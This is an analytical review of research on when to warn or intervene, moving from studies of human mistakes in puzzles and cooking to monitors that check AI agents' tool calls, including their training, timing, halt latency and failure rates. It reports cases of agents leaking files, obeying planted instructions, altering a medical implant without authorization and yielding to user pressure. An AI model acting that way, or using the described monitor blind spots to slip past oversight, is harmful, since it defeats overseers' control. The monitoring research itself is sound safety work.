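The students also repeated some steps and left out others, despite having written instructions. This makes it harder for an observer to judge people's actions by comparing them with an efficient plan. Weerawardhana and colleagues therefore tried to predict people's mistakes from their past moves alone, without projecting any suffixes.

The researchers used Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle on a six-by-six grid. Cars take up two cells and trucks three, and each vehicle can only move forwards or backwards. The player has to clear a path to the exit for one target car. In each puzzle, the researchers made one other vehicle forbidden, and moving it counted as reaching u. Players knew that one vehicle was forbidden and that they could solve the puzzle without moving it, but not which vehicle it was. The screen did not show when they had moved it.

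Each of 136 students solved one of ten puzzles, chosen at random. Sixty-six moved the forbidden vehicle, and 54 of those did so more than once.

The researchers looked through the solutions for habits that came before a forbidden move. Players who made room around the forbidden vehicle usually went on to move it. Those who moved it also tended to shuffle other vehicles back and forth. From these patterns, the team designed 15 features:

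- Four describe the area around the forbidden vehicle, such as how often a move opened up space next to it.
- Four describe the target car's way out, such as how often a move put another vehicle in its path.
- Five describe the solution so far: its length, how that compares with the shortest safe solution, how many vehicles have moved, how many moves undid the previous one, and how often the board returned to its starting position.
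- Two record how many moves the player made before first moving the forbidden vehicle, once as a plain count and once relative to the shortest safe solution.

For each player who moved the forbidden vehicle, the team cut the record one, two or three moves before it first happened. They trained classifiers for each distance on 70% of the solutions and tested them on the rest. These are the F-scores:

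| Method | One move ahead | Two moves ahead | Three moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Goal recognition, equal priors | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Goal recognition, u twice as likely | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Goal recognition, d twice as likely | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

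(Three of these scores do not match the precision and recall printed beside them. The decision tree's 0.89 should be 0.79, naive Bayes's 0.83 should be 0.80, and goal recognition's 0.67 should be 0.61.)

A warning three moves ahead gives the player time to try something else, so a score that doesn't fall with distance would be very useful.

### What did the classifier learn?

The test set contained only about 41 solutions, and the reported recall figures are consistent with 21 of them being unsafe. If so, logistic regression caught 20 of the 21 one move ahead and raised two false alarms. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 0.76 to nearly 1.

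The researchers also designed the features after looking through the players' solutions, and they don't mention first setting any aside for the test. The features may therefore suit these 136 people better than they would other people.

The two features about the first forbidden move look suspicious because a record that stops before that move contains nothing to count. If the program took their values from the complete solution, they would reveal the answer. Neither is among the 11 features that logistic regression selected, so they can't explain the score of 0.93.

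There may also be a less obvious leak. Weerawardhana and colleagues describe how they shortened the unsafe solutions but not whether they shortened the safe ones. If they didn't, the classifier was comparing unfinished puzzles with finished ones, in which the target car's path is clear. An observer of a live player would not have that clue.

The bigger problem is that the outcome depended heavily on the puzzle. In three of the puzzles, none of the 50 players moved the forbidden vehicle, and in two others all 21 did. A program that ignored the moves and always predicted the more common outcome for each puzzle would have an F-score of 0.87 on the 136 solutions. That score is slightly inflated, because the same solutions determine which outcome is more common. In a test of this size, the difference between 0.87 and 0.93 is about three solutions.

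Features such as the average space around certain vehicles differ from one board to another, so the classifier may have partly learned to identify the boards, even though the puzzle's identity was not one of its inputs. That would also explain why logistic regression did equally well at every distance.

Past moves may well give useful warning of a mistake, but a convincing test would have to keep some puzzles out of the training data altogether. Only the classifiers had learned from examples, which weakens the comparison with goal recognition as it does the paper's benchmark tests.

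### Hints instead of blocks

In a follow-up study, Weerawardhana used the logistic regression classifier to watch people as they played. When it predicted that the next move would be forbidden, the player saw a menu with five options:

- see how many moves are left in the shortest safe solution
- see the best next move
- see which vehicles have to move
- restart the puzzle
- ignore the message.

A planner worked out the answers from the current board, treating the forbidden vehicle as a fixed obstacle. Choosing "ignore" twice in a row switched the observer off.

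The study had 135 usable records. Weerawardhana used the 136 players from the first study as the comparison group, so players were not randomly assigned to get hints. The new study also used three new puzzles, and its program immediately undid any forbidden move and showed an alert.

The analysis left out 44 players who received no hints. Of the other 91, 65 moved the forbidden vehicle, or 71%, compared with 49% in the first study. Leaving out the players whom the observer never flagged removes many who were doing well, so the higher rate doesn't show that hints made people less careful. The alert after a forbidden move counted as a hint, so the 44 had presumably never made a forbidden move. Including them gives 65 out of 135, or 48%, practically the same as without hints.

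The hints had little chance to prevent harm. The classifier needed some moves as input, so the observer gave no hints until the player had made as many moves as the shortest solution contained. Fifty-two players moved the forbidden vehicle before then. The study therefore mostly shows how people behaved *after* the harm, which in this case the program could simply undo.

Hints may have helped with the rest of the puzzle. The table gives the average number of moves for people who moved the forbidden vehicle, with the number of players in brackets.

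| Puzzle | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 190 (8) | 157 (8) |
| P4 | 67 (7) | 55 (9) |
| P7 | 81 (9) | 99 (3) |
| P9 | 66 (14) | 44 (7) |
| P10 | 81 (9) | 58 (8) |
| P3 | 36 (12) | 72 (12) |
| P5 | 32 (7) | 55 (9) |

In P3 and P5, moving the forbidden vehicle opens a shortcut that the automatic undo closed off, so longer solutions were to be expected there. In four of the other five puzzles, solutions were shorter with hints. This is encouraging, but the undo may partly explain it, since it stopped people from exploring further along a forbidden route. Among players who never moved the forbidden vehicle, solutions were longer with hints in all six puzzles that allow a comparison. But the group with hints included only people whom the observer had flagged, so they were probably finding the puzzle difficult anyway.

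Players chose from the menu 593 times, asking for the best next move in 58% of cases and ignoring the message in 25%. Only 5% of choices were for the list of vehicles that had to move, which would have left more of the thinking to the player. Someone who keeps asking for the next move is letting the planner solve the puzzle, which is fine if the aim is to avoid harm but less so if the person is supposed to learn.

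### A smartwatch in the kitchen

*PrISM-Observer* (Arakawa, Yakura and Goel, 2024) is an assistant for everyday tasks such as cooking, where the usual mistake is forgetting a step. It runs on a smartwatch and detects sound and wrist movement. It can remind the user shortly before a step, or only if the user seems to have missed it.

The watch identifies individual steps correctly only about half of the time, so the assistant combines its readings with a map of the orders in which people usually do things. For each important step, it estimates the time remaining as

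Σ P(*s*) Σ P(τ) × time along τ,

where the first sum runs over the steps *s* that the user may be on now, and the second over the paths τ from there to the important step. The assistant also measures how uncertain this estimate is. When the uncertainty drops below a set level and the estimate holds steady, it starts a timer. In the cooking study, a reminder came 15 seconds before the expected moment, and a notice about a forgotten step came 15 seconds after it, unless the watch had detected the step in the meantime.

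Arakawa and colleagues first tested the timing on recordings without mistakes. Compared with a timer set at the start of the task, the assistant cut the average error from 119.5 to 61.5 seconds in cooking and from 50.1 to 22.3 seconds in making a latte. The error hardly changed in wound cleaning (from 26.8 to 24.1 seconds), where the steps always come in the same order. The one-minute error in cooking is still large for a reminder that should come 15 seconds early.

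Ten people then used the assistant while frying an egg and a sausage. They chose which steps they wanted help with and deliberately skipped some. The assistant correctly decided whether to report a forgotten step in 22 of 25 cases. Participants rated the timing of 20 of the 27 messages at least five out of seven. These are good results for such an unreliable sensor, but people skip steps by accident much less often than these participants did on purpose. In an ordinary kitchen, a larger share of the messages would be false alarms.

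One participant who got a false alarm commented that they were not much annoyed and felt that the assistant was just checking. It may have helped that the message was worded as a question about whether they had done the step. Another participant was "a bit sad" when the assistant failed to notice a skipped step. The assistant told a third that they should have wiped the pan, but the sausage was already in it. It also mistook one person's sausage for an egg at the start and kept giving reminders too early, and she had no way to correct it.

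A notice about a forgotten step leaves careful users alone, but it only helps if they can still go back. When a mistake is irreversible, a reminder beforehand can prevent it, though it also interrupts people who would have remembered. The choice also depends on how well the sensor detects the step. Arakawa and colleagues used reminders for adding a few drops of water to the pan, because the watch could rarely detect that step and would have kept reporting it as forgotten.

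### When warnings stop working

Each session in the kitchen lasted about half an hour, but over months of use, people may react less and less to a warning because they have seen it so often. This is called *habituation*, and it can happen even if the warning is always right. People may also learn that a warning is usually wrong and sensibly stop trusting it. *Alarm fatigue* is when so many alarms go off that people respond late or not at all. Fewer false alarms should restore trust, but reducing habituation may also require fewer or more varied warnings.

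The expected-cost rule for when to warn assumed that a warning always works. Suppose instead that the person heeds 80% of warnings, that each warning causes a loss of 1 by interrupting the person, and that the harm would cause a loss of 100. If the only alternative is to stay silent, a warning is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.0125. Now suppose that each false alarm makes the person one percentage point less likely to heed a warning in each of five real dangers later. A false alarm then causes an extra loss of 5 × 0.01 × 100 = 5, and the observer should wait until the probability exceeds about 0.07. The numbers are invented, but they show that the damage to later warnings can easily exceed the loss from the interruption.

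The student experiments offer some evidence that people disregard notices. In the antivirus task, only one participant clicked on the licence agreement, though 21% later said they had read it. In the email task, the danger signs included a browser warning about an expired certificate. Students who visited the unsafe site agreed almost as strongly as the others that they avoid sites after such warnings (3.5 versus 3.8 out of 5).

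In the hint study, players chose "ignore" from the menu 24% of the time for their first message and 35% for the third and fourth, after which the share fell to about 30%. The rise could be an early sign of habituation, but the players who kept receiving messages were not a random sample, because those who ignored two in a row had switched the observer off. Weerawardhana calls for longer studies, as do Arakawa and colleagues.

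Weerawardhana expects people to disable security software that only blocks what they want to do, and argues for treating them as partners. This is plausible, but the hint study did not test it, because no group had blocks without hints. Letting people choose their own warnings, as the smartwatch assistant does, should also make them less likely to switch the assistant off. One participant declined the reminder about oil, saying he never forgets it. He may well be right about his own cooking, but most of the students in the phishing study were just as sure of themselves, and given the same choice they might have switched off the warning they needed most.

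## How well do monitors of AI agents time their interventions?

Unlike a person, an AI agent usually can't ignore a warning or switch the observer off, because the software that runs it can hold each action until a monitor has checked it. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email or running a command, the monitor receives the task, the agent's permissions, the prefix and the proposed call. The software makes the call only if the monitor approves it. In principle, such a monitor can wait to intervene until the agent proposes the last preventable step, provided it recognizes that step at the time.

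StepSafe, the monitor built by Gu and colleagues, is a small language model that answers Continue, Ask or Stop. Before answering, it writes out its reasoning. It also names the rule at risk and cites the earliest record that supports its answer, so a person can check why it intervened.

### Judging a run and judging a step

Many existing monitors were not trained to time interventions. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were trained on complete runs, each labeled as safe or unsafe. That label doesn't show at which step the run became dangerous, or how long the harm could still have been prevented. Content filters such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard classify the text of messages, which gives little sign of harm when an agent emails a harmless-looking file to someone who has no right to see it.

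Training a step-by-step monitor with a single reward for each run can also penalize correct decisions. If the monitor correctly allows four steps and then misses the harm at the fifth, a low reward for the run penalizes all five decisions.

### Three marks on a harmful run

Gu and colleagues' training data therefore has three marks on every harmful run:

- the *signal*, the first step at which the risk is visible
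- the *boundary*, the step that violates the rules
- the *last preventable step*.

Suppose an agent has permission to compile a staff report. It reads the personnel file (step 1), writes the report (step 2), looks up the address of an outside consultant whom nobody mentioned (step 3), attaches the personnel file to a draft addressed to the consultant (step 4) and sends it (step 5). The signal is step 3, the boundary is step 4 and the last preventable step is step 5. During training, each ruling earns a score that depends on where it falls:

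| Stage | In the example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | steps 1 and 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | step 3 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, with the harm still to come | step 4 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | none | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | step 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

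A question scores lower the closer the agent gets to the harm, because an answer takes time. Asking at step 5 scores −1, the same as letting the agent send the email. That is harsh, because a question also pauses the agent in this system, so the email would not go out at least until somebody answered.

The table also implicitly sets a penalty for each kind of error. On a safe step, continuing scores 2 points more than intervening. On a step that needs an intervention, the best intervention scores 2 points more than continuing. On their own, these scores would train the monitor to treat a false alarm and a missed harm as equally bad, and so to intervene whenever an intervention is more likely than not to be needed. But the training also gives the two kinds of step equal total weight. If a tenth of the steps need an intervention, each of those counts about nine times as much as a safe step,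 and an ideal monitor would intervene once the probability passed roughly 10%. The penalty for a missed harm therefore depends on the mix of training data, and it is the same whether the agent wipes a server or emails the wrong colleague.

### Comparing answers at the same prefix

To learn from these scores, the monitor goes through each recorded run several times and may answer differently each time. The training method compares an answer only with the other answers given at the same prefix:

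advantage of an answer = its score − average score of the other answers.

Suppose that the monitor's four answers at step 3 of the example are Ask, Ask, Stop and Continue, which score 1, 1, 0.5 and −1. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other three. Each Ask therefore has an advantage of 1 − (1 + 0.5 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.83, Stop has about 0.17 and Continue has about −1.83. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. The monitor's behavior at step 5 does not affect the training signal from step 3.

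If all the answers agree, even on something wrong, every advantage is zero and the monitor learns nothing. A second training signal covers these cases. A copy of the monitor acts as a teacher that can see the marks, and the monitor learns to reason more like the teacher. A safe step has no violation to explain, so the monitor uses its own false alarms to write rules for when an apparent violation is harmless. The program keeps a rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms tested and none of the matching real violations.

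Gu and colleagues tested how much the comparison at the same prefix adds by training otherwise similar monitors with different ways of assigning credit. With one reward per run, the monitor missed 31.5% of harms and left 73.4% of safe runs alone. With the same-prefix comparison, it missed 26.4% and left 70.1% alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from intervening more often. The full training sequence began with imitating the correct rulings, which raised the share of safe runs left alone from 64.1% to 81.8% and hardly changed the misses. Adding the same-prefix comparison then gave a better trade-off, cutting the misses from 35.4% to 27.2% while disturbing only 2.7 percentage points more of the safe runs.

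### How many harms did the monitors catch in time?

The main test used 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. In the table, a monitor misses a harmful run if it doesn't intervene at or before the last preventable step. It leaves a safe run alone if it never intervenes.

| Monitor | Type | Harmful runs missed | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 18.0% | 82.5% |
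| Claude Sonnet 5 | General model | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | Judges steps | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe-4B | Judges steps | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | Judges steps | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Judges messages | 47.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Judges messages | 75.6% | 48.7% |
| AgentDoG | Judges whole runs | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ShieldAgent | Judges whole runs | 4.7% | 34.7% |

ShieldAgent misses the fewest harms because it intervenes in almost everything, including 65.3% of the safe runs. Few people would keep using an agent that a monitor interrupted so often. StepSafe-4B does better on both measures than StepGuard, the earlier step-by-step monitor by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol, given only a suitable prompt, beats both versions of StepSafe on both measures. StepSafe's advantage is that it is small enough for an organisation to run itself.

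Qwen3Guard's results show why detection and timing need separate measures. It flagged 43.7% of the harmful runs at some point but only 24.4% in time, so nearly half of its correct alarms came after the harm.

A monitor also needs to tell harmful runs from safe ones that look like them. Gu and colleagues formed 327 pairs, each with a harmful and a safe run of the same task. StepSafe-4B classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs, flagged both in 16.5% and flagged neither in 7.3%.

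Monitors would leave a smaller share of safe runs alone on longer tasks. If the average safe run had ten steps and false alarms were independent, leaving 80% of safe runs alone would mean a false alarm on about 2.2% of steps. At that rate, only 11% of safe runs with 100 steps would finish without an interruption.

### When did the first intervention come?

For StepSafe-4B, the first intervention in a harmful run came at these points:

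| First intervention | Share of harmful runs |
|---|---|
| Two or more steps before the last preventable step | 19.5% |
| One step before | 29.4% |
| At the last preventable step | 29.7% |
| Later or never | 21.3% |

Gu and colleagues call the middle two rows timely, since stopping one step early loses at most one harmless action. By that standard, the first intervention was timely in 59.1% of the harmful runs. The larger StepSafe-8B missed only 10.9% of 1,260 harmful runs in which the agent had acted before the harm. It intervened exactly at the last preventable step in 29.3%, almost the same share as the smaller version. If the two sets of figures cover the same runs, the larger version caught all of the extra harms before that step.

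It is hard to tell from these figures whether earlier intervention is worse, because training and the test score early interventions differently. In training, a question asked at the signal earns the full +1, even if the last preventable step is four steps away. The test counts the same question as early and groups it with alarms about something unrelated. A better measure would compare each first intervention with all three marks and count questions separately from blocks.

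### Who placed the marks?

GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, placed the marks after reading each complete run, and a second model checked them. People had labelled or constructed the benchmarks' safe and unsafe runs, but nobody ran experiments to establish when each harm could no longer be prevented.

Gu and colleagues checked the marks by comparing the share of harmful runs each monitor flagged at any time with the share it flagged by the last preventable step. The two measures ranked 14 monitors almost identically and differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of them. This is good evidence that the marks are not too early, because early marks would turn many correct interventions into misses. But the check can't detect marks that are too late, since the two shares would also agree perfectly if the labelling model had marked the final step of every run. Late marks are the more dangerous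 error, because they give a monitor credit for stopping a harm that has already happened.

StepSafe may also have an advantage over the other trained monitors because its training labels were produced by the same procedure as the test labels. It could have learned patterns specific to the labelling model as well as how to judge when to intervene. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did better than StepSafe.

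Using recorded runs also limits the test, which ends when the monitor answers Ask or Stop and so doesn't show what the agent would have done next. A real agent might try the same thing another way. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) had simulated users pressure agents over conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. Of the conversations in which the agent first refused a harmful request, it later complied in 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27% for the older GPT-4o and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Those agents had refused on their own rather than being blocked by a monitor, but a monitor that stops a first attempt probably has to recognize a second one too.

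### When the visible sign comes too late

The three marks always come in order, with the signal no later than the last preventable step, because the labelling instructions require it. In coding work, the signal often comes after the last preventable step. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents working at a command line. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7. Recovery became impossible around step 12, but the first observable failure appeared only around step 16. Monitors that watched the steps taken so far detected between 3.7% and 8.7% of the failures before it was too late.

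In such runs, waiting for a visible failure is too late, so a monitor has to judge the proposed action before there are any results. HiSentinel, the monitor built by Zhao and colleagues, learns to do this from hindsight. A large teacher model is given a proposed action and what happened afterwards, and learns whether an intervention was warranted. A much smaller student model is given only the task, the prefix and the proposed action, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. It copies the teacher only in cases where seeing what happened afterwards led the teacher to the right answer and made it more confident in it.

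The student either allows the action, redirects the agent with a short piece of advice, or pauses the run to ask a human for something only a human can supply, such as a missing requirement or a permission. The aim is to help the agent finish its task, so the student should not intervene on a clumsy action if the agent is already recovering from it. GPT-5.5 labelled the training examples by this standard, and human reviewers rejected 25.3% of the interventions it proposed. The labels are still judgements, because each recorded run shows only what happened after the action the agent took, not what would have happened after an intervention.

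This test used live agents, unlike the StepSafe test. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed with and without the larger student model (1.7 billion parameters).

| Agent | 50 standard tasks: alone | With monitor | 100 tasks with missing details: alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

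The gains are all positive but small. For Qwen3-Coder on the standard tasks, the monitor turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure. If the monitor made no difference, a result like this would happen by chance about 4% of the time. For Sonnet 4.6, the stronger agent, the gain was three tasks in each set. To save computing time, Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of the monitor that reused stored intermediate results. In principle this shouldn't change any ruling, but tiny numerical differences altered a few, and Qwen3-Coder completed 18 standard tasks instead of 22. That four-task difference, from such a minor change, is more than half of the reported gain of seven.

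HiSentinel intervened 242 times in the 50 standard tasks, nearly five times per task. The team judged 109 of these interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. SWE-PRM, an existing method that gives the agent feedback every five steps, intervened 284 times. Only three of its interventions were beneficial, and it rescued one task and spoiled six. Choosing when to intervene seems to help a good deal, but HiSentinel's student model was also trained specifically to write useful advice, so better timing can't explain the whole difference.

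Zhao and colleagues also found that the coding agent completed fewer tasks with weaker versions of the monitor, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more mistakes. They suggest that the agent can often recognize mistaken advice and carry on, whereas an error the monitor misses ends up in the code. This reasoning favors intervening readily when the monitor only gives advice, but it would not apply to a monitor that blocks actions.

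### Reading a model's internal states

The monitors discussed so far all give their verdicts in words. Jiao and Anderson (2026) argue in *Agent Safety from Within* that a model may register a danger internally and fail to report it. They took 180 pairs of runs that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent was calling. In one pair, the safe version of a login tool has parameters called "username" and "password", each with a description. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and describes neither, so the agent isn't told which one takes the password.

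The verdicts of three monitors of the usual kind ranked the unsafe version of a run above the other version no more often than chance. But a single direction in the monitors' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models.

Jiao and Anderson's own monitor, TACIT, uses this information directly. It feeds the run so far into an ordinary language model, takes a vector **x** of activations from a middle layer, and computes

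score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**u** · **x** + *c*))),

where training on labelled runs sets the weights **u** and the constant *c*. The language model itself doesn't change. It is also separate from the agent, so TACIT can watch an agent whose internal states are secret. Since it writes no text, a verdict takes about 40 milliseconds, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard.

On complete runs, TACIT's best version averaged an F-score of 86.2 out of 100 across six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for AgentDoG, the best existing monitor. Much of the lead came from training on the same benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn, the averages were 65.7 and 61.1.

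Timing is another matter. TACIT can score any prefix, and Jiao and Anderson show what happens in two harmful runs. In one, the user asks for a note about a budget, and the note contains planted instructions to email a week of search history to an outsider. The score was 0.31 after the request and jumped to 0.98 when the agent searched for the note, well before the email. In the other run, a patient asks the agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorization:

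| Latest event | TACIT's score |
|---|---|
| The patient makes the request | 0.81 |
| The agent looks up the patient's feedback | 0.82 |
| The feedback arrives | 0.63 |
| The agent changes the implant's settings | 0.90 |
| The system confirms the change | 0.92 |
| The agent tells the patient | 0.88 |

The threshold is 0.5, so a monitor that acted on this score would have stopped the run at the request, before the agent had done anything. It would also have stopped an agent that was about to refuse or to refer the patient to a doctor.

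Probability thresholds had the same difficulty in the example of the pit on the grid. TACIT learned from complete runs whether harm occurs *somewhere*, so its score on a partial run is closer to an estimate of P, the probability that the agent is on a harmful course, than to a warning that the next step is irreversible. A request about a neural implant raises P on its own. In this run, a threshold of 0.85 would have triggered exactly when the agent proposed the new settings, but such a number is easy to pick after seeing the scores. Jiao and Anderson suggest a threshold that starts loose and tightens as the run goes on. They leave a proper test, with labels on individual steps and live agents, to future work.

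### The mildest intervention that works

A well-timed intervention can still be heavier than it needs to be. BLINDSPOT includes a template for finding the least restrictive one that prevents the harm. It takes a recorded run, goes back to the state just before the dangerous action, and tries alternatives from there:

1. Restore the prefix and a snapshot of the environment, so that every alternative starts from the same situation.
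2. List the possible interventions. They include warning the agent, consulting the policy, narrowing the request, asking for clarification, requesting approval, blocking the action and referring it to a human.
3. For each one, record whether the harm still occurs, how much of the task survives, and what the intervention costs.
4. Choose the cheapest intervention that prevents the harm.

In an example from Asif and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a confidential quarterly report to an outside consultant and says that management has already approved it, but the system has no valid approval on record. Blocking the email prevents the leak but ends the task. Requesting approval is the better choice because it also prevents the leak and still lets the agent send the report if a manager agrees.

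This procedure would fill the gap left by StepSafe's recorded runs if someone runs the alternatives. The template distinguishes branches that the benchmark has executed from those it has only checked against the rules or estimated. An estimate of what an agent would do after a warning is much weaker evidence than a run.

The rule also assumes that the observer knows the harm is coming, but in a live run the observer has only a probability, P. Suppose that requesting approval carries a loss of 5 and always works, a warning carries a loss of 1 and works 80% of the time, and the harm carries a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5 for approval and 1 + 20P for a warning, so the warning is better when P is below 0.2. The template always excludes the warning, however, because it doesn't reliably prevent the harm.

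The best evidence that the form of an intervention matters comes from Veer, the monitor by Yang and colleagues that takes an unwanted warranty out of a shopping agent's basket. Veer works out from the user's instruction what the user has authorized, and nothing on the website can later expand that authorization. It then predicts what each proposed action would bring about. It doesn't count outcomes that still need a further action, so a warranty in the basket becomes a reason to interrupt only when the agent proposes to pay. By design, Veer therefore tends to intervene at the last step at which it can prevent the outcome. It can wait until then because the basket is still easy to change.

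Veer plans all its clicks before it acts on the page, since trying things out on a live website could itself do damage. It then makes the clicks one at a time and checks the result of each. If the page doesn't respond as expected, it makes a new plan for the same correction.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Veer that detected the same problems but blocked the action instead of making repairs. On the 88 tasks with a single deceptive element, the agent completed 50.0% without falling for the deception, compared with 85.2% when Veer made repairs and 60.2% with no monitor. The blocked agents mostly avoided the deception, but many failed to finish the task. Blocking instead of repairing was therefore enough to make a monitor that intervened at a sensible moment worse on this measure than no monitor.

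Repair isn't always possible. On a second benchmark, Veer cut the rate of deceptive outcomes from 37.5% to 0.3%, but the agent safely completed only 41.0% of the tasks, up from 28.6%. Two of the seven kinds of deception in the benchmark, such as a price that changes along the way, leave no clearly safe way to finish, so the right intervention is to stop or ask the user.

### When the halt itself takes time

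StepSafe, HiSentinel and Veer all judge an action before it runs. Some deployed safeguards instead let the agent keep working while they monitor it, and stop it after an alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a combination of sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

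If an observer takes 35 seconds to halt an agent, an agent that acts every five seconds can take seven more steps before it stops, and one that acts every second can take 35. The observer's last chance to prevent the harm therefore comes earlier than the last preventable step marked on a recorded run. If the halt takes *L* seconds and the agent takes one step every *t* seconds, the observer has to decide at least *L*/*t* steps before the harm. StepSafe-4B's "timely" interventions all came at the last preventable step or one step before it, so none of them would stop the five-second agent in time.

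Deciding whether to halt an agent can take much longer than halting it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, from August 2026, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the process keeps running while they check, an agent that takes a step every five seconds will take another 360 steps in that time. This delay may be acceptable inside a sealed sandbox, or for a harm that builds up over hours. An irreversible payment or deletion needs a check that holds the call until a decision is made.

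## When is an alarm worth acting on?

The value of acting on an alarm is the difference between what happens with the intervention and what happens without it. An accurate monitor predicts only what happens without it, so an alarm can be correct and early and still not be worth acting on. If the agent would fail even after the intervention, intervening gains nothing, while every false alarm interrupts an agent that would have succeeded.

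### The value of a restart

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work this out for a simple intervention. When the alarm goes off, the AI agent abandons its attempt and starts again from scratch with whatever budget is left. Let *r* be the chance that the new attempt succeeds. There are three cases:

- If there is no alarm, nothing changes.
- If the alarm stops a run that would have failed, the chance of success rises from 0 to *r*.
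- If the alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, the chance of success falls from 1 to *r*, a loss of 1 − *r*.

Let *m* be the share of runs that are caught failures and *n* the share that are falsely alarmed successes. The change in the success rate is then

G = *rm* − (1 − *r*)*n*.

This assumes that the monitor uses none of the agent's budget and that, on a given task, the new attempt's result doesn't depend on the alarm or on how the old attempt would have ended.

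Suppose half of the runs would fail, and the monitor correctly judges 90% of those and 90% of the rest. Then *m* is 0.45, *n* is 0.05, and G = 0.5*r* − 0.05. The table compares this monitor with a perfect one and with restarting every run, in percentage points.

| Success rate of a restart (*r*) | Restart on alarm | Restart every run | Restart on a perfect alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −50 | 0 |
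| 0.1 | 0 | −40 | +5 |
| 0.5 | +20 | 0 | +25 |
| 0.8 | +35 | +30 | +40 |

The monitor is 90% accurate in every row. Restarting everything would gain 30 of the 35 points in the last row, so the monitor adds only 5. It adds the most when a new attempt is about as likely to succeed as the old one.

The identity includes only finished tasks, so it leaves out the benefit of stopping a run that would have done damage. If each failure does as much harm as losing *h* finished tasks, stopping the run when the alarm fires gains 0.45*h* − 0.05. This is positive when *h* exceeds 1/9, even if no restart succeeds.

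### What happened when agents restarted

Jain and Vedam ran a coding agent 194 times on 19 reported problems in SymPy, an open-source mathematics library. In the main test, the alarm depended only on time and went off whenever the agent was unfinished after 16 calls to the model. They recorded five attempts at each of seven problems with each of two models, allowing 30 calls per attempt. From these records they calculated what would have happened if the agent had started again each time the alarm went off.

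The success rate would have risen from 82.9% to 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. It would have fallen from 68.6% to 26.3% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, because that model often needed more than 16 calls to succeed.

Luna's gain of 2.3 points came from a single attempt. On one of the seven problems, four of the five attempts succeeded quickly, but the fifth was still going at call 16 and later failed. Restarting it at that point would have had an estimated 4/5 chance of success, which gives a gain of 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 ≈ 0.023. The gain did not reappear on 12 new problems. Luna solved seven of them before call 16 on every attempt, so the clock never went off. On the other five, its only success came at call 23, and a restart at call 16 would have prevented it.

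A statistical audit of the records compared restarting with continuing in 103 situations and could not establish which was better in any of them. This result reflects the small amount of data more than the merits of restarting. With five attempts per problem, the audit had little chance of determining which was better, since it would need 90 straight failures to show that a success rate is below 10%.

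In another test, an intervention eliminated a common failure without helping the agent solve more problems. On four hard problems, 90% of the agent's runs ended because it sent three badly formatted replies in a row. Clearing its conversation at that point, while keeping its edits, prevented all of these endings. But the agent then solved the problem in none of 20 runs, compared with one in 20 before, and the average cost rose by 57%.

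None of these experiments used a trained monitor. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* and found that the kind of restart mattered. Starting from scratch raised a coding agent's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while a restart that could reuse edits from the abandoned attempt raised it to 71.8%.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that the cause of the failure matters too. Another try may succeed if the run failed by bad luck, and a stronger model may succeed if the first was too weak. If the problem is too hard for any available model, neither will help.

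### When the interruption does the damage

Milder interventions can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a monitor that either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The monitor predicted failure well, rating a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of research questions, its interventions cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

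On the same questions, another model, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time when left alone and 51% with the monitor. With equally frequent interventions at random steps, it succeeded 49% of the time, so most of the loss came from being interrupted at all. Nearly all of the loss came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it. Even a monitor that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised the success rate by just 4 to 8 points, depending on the model.

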